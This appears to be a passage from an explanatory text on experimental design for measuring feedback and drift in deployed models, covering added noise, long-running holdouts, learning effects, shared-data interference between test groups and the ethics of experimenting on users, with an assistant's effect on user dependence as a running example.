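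Adding more noise to a model's predictions gives a more precise estimate of the feedback but makes the predictions worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) simulated a year of weekly predictions that fed back into their own inputs, and added noise to estimate the feedback and remove it. The natural noise had a standard deviation of 1. Added noise of 0.1 left the early predictions about as inaccurate as with no correction, 0.7 worked well, and 1.3 damaged the predictions more than it helped.

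### What breaks independence

The calculation of 40,000 assumes that each observation gets its own random draw. If the company instead draws one value of e for each country, a strike in one country can raise requests from everybody there and look like an effect of that country's draw. Suppose each draw covers 1,000 users, and the noise in any two users' requests has a correlation of 0.01. The 1,000 users then provide as much information as about 91 independent users, and the operator needs about 440,000 users in total. Keeping the same draw for a user all year causes a similar problem, because 52 weeks of that user's records are not 52 independent observations.

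Users may also affect one another. If someone who got an extra verdict shows it to a friend who got one fewer, the friend's behaviour partly reflects the other group's treatment, and the comparison will usually understate the effect.

More data will not help if the added noise, e, depends on the state of the system. For example, engineers might switch the noise off in busy weeks, or a safety filter might rewrite some of the added verdicts. The analyst should use the original random draw and record separately what reached the user.

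### Holdouts that last for years

To measure habits that take a year to form, the operator needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group kept away from a model or an update.

Facebook has kept a holdout group for advertising since 2013. It assigns people at random when they sign up, and they do not know which group they are in. In 2022 the holdout contained 0.5% of 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people, who saw almost no adverts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people from the two groups for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). Five of the seven authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, at the time of the research.

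Those who saw adverts had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week than the holdout. The researchers also offered people money to give up Facebook for a month, and some of the offers were real. The median price was $31.04 for people who saw adverts and $31.95 for the holdout, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both groups experienced a pandemic and the rise of competing apps during those nine years, so neither development can explain the gap in time spent.

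However, the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month. If adverts had driven away the people who disliked them most, those who remained would look more content than the original group. An analyst studying drift should therefore track everyone originally assigned to a group, because a change in who uses a system is part of the drift to be explained.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also describe a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which adverts had three times the effect on listening that a one-month test would have shown. Few companies run experiments for that long. According to *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), many experiments last only days or weeks, and many firms call one "long-run" once its result is statistically significant, even if behaviour is still changing. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, says that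 most long holdouts end without anyone having learned anything, and recommends them only when there is a strong reason to expect users' responses to change over time.

A single holdout would not separate all the causes of drift in the assistant's conversations. Suppose the share of conversations asking for a decision rises from 4% to 7% among most users, and from 4% to 5.5% in a holdout that keeps last year's version. The updates then caused 1.5 points of the rise. But changes in the outside world may not explain all of the other 1.5 points, because last year's version also gives verdicts and may still be changing its users.

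A third group could use an assistant that never gives verdicts. If that group's share rises from 4% to 4.5%, last year's version accounts for one more percentage point. The remaining half point would have happened without verdicts, though other features of the assistant may have contributed to it.

### Measuring what users have learned

Even a clean comparison between two versions mixes their immediate effects with the habits users form. A version might get more requests for decisions only because it ends each reply by offering to choose. If the company removed the offer, those requests would stop at once, but a habit of relying on the assistant would persist.

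People may learn to ignore all adverts after seeing poor ones, or to look at them after seeing good ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising team measured this learning. Two groups of users first get the same treatment, to check that they behave alike. They then get different treatments for several months. Finally, both get the same treatment again, and any remaining difference must come from their earlier exposure.

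The assistant's operator could have it respond to one group of users with verdicts and the other with questions for three months, then respond to both with questions. If 6% of the first group's conversations still asked for a decision in the following week, compared with 5% of the second group's, the extra percentage point would be learned behaviour. The operator should measure this before the first group's habits fade. If the assistant has memory, the operator would also have to switch it off in the final period, because the same model may answer the two groups differently if it has stored different facts about them.

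One drawback is that the results arrive only at the end. To follow learning as it happened, Google also gave the new treatment, for one day only, to a group it chose afresh each day from a large pool of users on the ordinary treatment. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same adverts but had different histories, so a difference in their behaviour showed what the long-term group had learned.

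Google tracked ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If half of such a change happens in the first 30 days, only about 28% of it will have happened by the end of a two-week test.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the learning to the relevance of earlier adverts and the quality of the pages they led to. Because of the long-term effects, Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business, although short tests might have suggested that more adverts would raise revenue.

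Hohnhold and colleagues identified users by browser cookies, which people can delete, so critics asked whether the results only reflected people who keep cookies for a long time. The team considers this unlikely because the quality of the adverts predicted the results, and cookie deletion would not explain that.

A simpler approach is to track the difference between two groups during one experiment. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) applied it to a Microsoft app, with about 300,000 users in each group. A new feature reduced views of the app's regular page in the first week, but by the end of the third week the effect was no longer significant. The paper attributes the early change to user learning. But the feature appeared only the first time people opened the app after an update, so the effect may have faded because most people had already opened the updated app. Hohnhold and colleagues found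 it practically impossible to correct for such changes with statistical models, so they ended their experiments by giving both groups the same treatment.

### When both groups train the same model

These designs assume that one group's treatment does not affect the other group. Retraining can violate this assumption, a problem called interference. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) gives the example of a video site that tests a formula favouring longer videos. The treatment group watches more of these videos, and the site then trains both groups' models on data that include the treatment group's viewing records. The control group's recommendations change even though its formula has not.

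Training both versions of the model on everyone's ratings can lead to a wrong explanation of drift. Suppose that, with separate training, requests for decisions would rise from 4% to 7% in the group that gets verdicts and from 4% to 5% in the control group. If the company trains both versions on the pooled ratings, the control version may become more decisive, and requests in its group may reach 6%. The analyst would then attribute one point of the rise to the verdicts instead of two, and might attribute the rest to changes in the world.

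Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias and report evidence of it from a large recommendation system. The experiment assigned whole countries to treatment (25%) or control, and the treatment promoted recently published content. Engagement with recent content also rose in control countries whose users had similar tastes to users in treated countries. Among treated countries, similarity to other treated countries made almost no difference.

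We would expect this pattern if records from treated countries had influenced the recommendations in control countries. But the experiment did not randomise how similar the countries were to one another. Countries with similar tastes may also have followed the same news, or their users may have shared content directly. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not fully rigorous evidence.

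### Can a biased test still pick the better algorithm?

A company may only want to know which of two algorithms is better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies when shared data lead to the wrong choice. It uses a standard model in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality. In one example, a site recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings.

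Suppose one company satisfies 80% of its customers and another satisfies 20%. A greedy algorithm tries each once, then always recommends the company with the higher average. In 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), the good company fails to satisfy its first customer and the bad company satisfies its first customer. The good company's average is then zero, and the bad company's always stays above zero, so the algorithm recommends the bad company forever.

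Suppose the site tests the greedy algorithm against one that keeps trying both companies, and both learn from the same ratings. The second algorithm soon reveals which company is better, but it gives some of its own users poor recommendations in the process. The greedy algorithm learns from those ratings without having to make the poor recommendations, so it wins the test. If the site then gives the greedy algorithm to everyone, the exploration it relied on stops.

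Li and colleagues prove that the comparison can reverse in this way when the worse algorithm explores too little. In the cases they studied where the worse algorithm explored too much, the test still ranked the two correctly. A correct ranking may be enough to choose a version, but explaining drift also requires knowing the size of the effect.

They also propose a warning test. As the company gives more users the apparently better algorithm, the average outcome for all users should improve. If it falls, the company may have ranked the algorithms wrongly. But this test compares different periods, so a recession could lower the average and cause a false alarm. This can't happen in their model, where the quality of each option never changes. A real company could reduce the risk by giving the algorithm to different shares of users in several regions at the same time.

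### A reference model free of the other group's data

Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tried to measure the bias directly at a company that bids for advertising space. For two days, a new model handled all the traffic in the test and learned only from its own records. The researchers then froze it as a reference. For the next two days, the new model shared the traffic equally with the old model. The researchers trained four versions of the new model on the resulting mixed records and ran all four alongside the reference for three days.

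| Records used for training | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% interval | Share of adverts clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, own records only, from all traffic | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 | 1.19% |
| Everything in the mixed records | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 | 3.13% |
| Only the new model's half of the mixed records | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 | 2.58% |
| Mixed records, minus the old model's auctions where the new model would have bid less | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 | 1.97% |
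| Mixed records, minus the old model's auctions where the two models disagreed strongly | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 | 0.79% |

The goal was to match the reference. The two filtered versions came closer to it than the version trained on everything, but the intervals are wide and overlap. The version trained only on its own half of the records was almost as far from the reference as the version trained on everything. Interference cannot explain its gap, because it had no data from the old model, but less training data or ordinary variation between training runs might. In the researchers' simulation, by contrast, separating the records removed most of the distortion.

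The experiment covered one advertiser on one advertising exchange. Oh and colleagues kept it small because the design fixed each model's share of the traffic in advance, so they could not move traffic to whichever model was earning more.

### Three ways to keep the groups apart

| Design | What it does | Its price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each version learns only from its own users | Less data for each version, and two training systems to run |
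| Cluster randomisation | Whole countries or groups of similar users get the same version | Fewer independent units and less precise estimates; some influence still crosses between clusters |
| Alternating periods | Everyone gets one version, then everyone gets the other | Effects carry over between periods, and the world changes between them |

Brennan and colleagues point out that an experiment should block feedback between the two models but preserve the feedback between each model and its own users, which is part of that model's effect. Training each model only on data from its own users comes closest to this, but the model with the smaller group may do badly just because it has less data. A company could assign 10% of users to each model and leave the other 80% out of the comparison, so that both models learn from equally small groups. However, having less data may still reduce one algorithm's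 performance more than the other's.

Si proposes keeping all the data and weighting each record using a model's estimate of how likely it was to come from the treatment group. If the groups are the same size, a record with an 80% chance of coming from the treatment group gets a weight of 1.6 when training the treatment model and 0.4 when training the control model. Si tested the method only in simulations.

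In a simulation by Brennan and colleagues, ordinary randomisation sometimes made users appear to take up an algorithm's recommendations nearly ten times as often as they did. Separate data and clustering both reduced this bias. Clustering reduced it less, but did not add a new bias by leaving the models with too little data.

Alternating periods suit effects that appear and disappear quickly. If the assistant switched between verdicts and questions every week, habits from one week would carry over into the next, and the difference between the two kinds of week would understate the long-term effect. For an operator concerned about dependence, separate training for long-term groups is probably the best of the three designs, unless users influence one another a lot, in which case clusters are better.

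### Objections to experimenting on users

Some experiments, such as checkerboard detection, require deliberate errors. Wager and colleagues say that the artificial noise can usually be smaller than the noise already in the predictions, so it need not disturb the system much.

But smaller noise requires more people. In the example above, cutting s_e from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of observations from 1,600 to 40,000. If harm is proportional to the size of each error, the total harm is five times as large with the smaller noise. Smaller noise is safer overall only if harm grows faster than the square of the error, or if errors below a certain size do no harm. That may be true of a slight change in the ranking of search results. A verdict, by contrast, is either present or absent, so less noise means that a smaller share of users gets an altered reply, but the number of altered replies needed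 stays at about 400.

The operator can reduce the harm by randomising only where the choice is close. If a verdict and a question are almost equally good replies to a request, according to the company's best evidence, choosing at random does the user little harm. The lottery in the readmission study similarly favoured the option with the lower predicted risk. Randomising close choices also creates the overlap that Proposition 4 requires, but only for those requests. If just 10% of requests are close, the experiment supports no certain conclusions about the other 90%, where verdicts might have larger effects. Two replies that seem equally helpful today may also differ in how much they encourage dependence, which is what the operator is trying to find out.

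Some testing can take place before release. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose randomising predictions while collecting the training data, and argue that this may be cheaper and more ethical than experimenting with a deployed model. Randomising at this stage can show whether predictions affect the people who receive them, but it cannot detect habits that form over years of use.

A holdout may deprive people of a better product. This concern is less serious when nobody knows whether the new version is better, and the holdout can be small. If a company has 100 million users, a holdout of 0.5% contains 500,000 people. With one conversation from each, the standard error of a 7% share is about 0.04 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points. If the update fixes a known danger, the company should give everyone the fix and withhold only the rest of the update from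 the holdout. It could also recruit volunteers and tell them that versions may differ, but they may not respond as other users would.

People in a holdout can also reach the new model through, for example, a second account or a friend's phone. Suppose 20% of them do, while everyone in the main group uses it. If the groups differ by 1.2 points, dividing that by 0.8, the difference in their rates of use, gives an effect of 1.5 points on people whose use depended on their assignment. This treats the random assignment as an instrument, which requires that assignment affect behaviour only through use of the model. Moving the 20% into the other group instead could bias the estimate, because people who seek out a model probably differ from those who don't. The 20% may itself be hard to measure, since the company's log might not link the second account to the first.

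The most difficult objection is that a model can affect a whole society, including the people in the holdout. Suppose an assistant raises the share of conversations asking for a decision by three percentage points. One point comes from people's own use of the assistant. The other two come from a new social norm that asking a machine is a sensible way to decide, which spreads to the holdout as well. The experiment then finds an effect of only one point, and the analyst wrongly attributes the other two to causes other than the model.

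Randomising towns or countries would capture norms that stay within their borders, but would leave far fewer units to compare. It would miss changes that spread through international media or affect people outside the experiment. Hohnhold and colleagues note a smaller version of this problem at Google, where experiments on users could not measure how advertisers and publishers responded. Once an assistant has influenced how people everywhere make decisions, no unaffected group remains for comparison, so a larger sample would not help.
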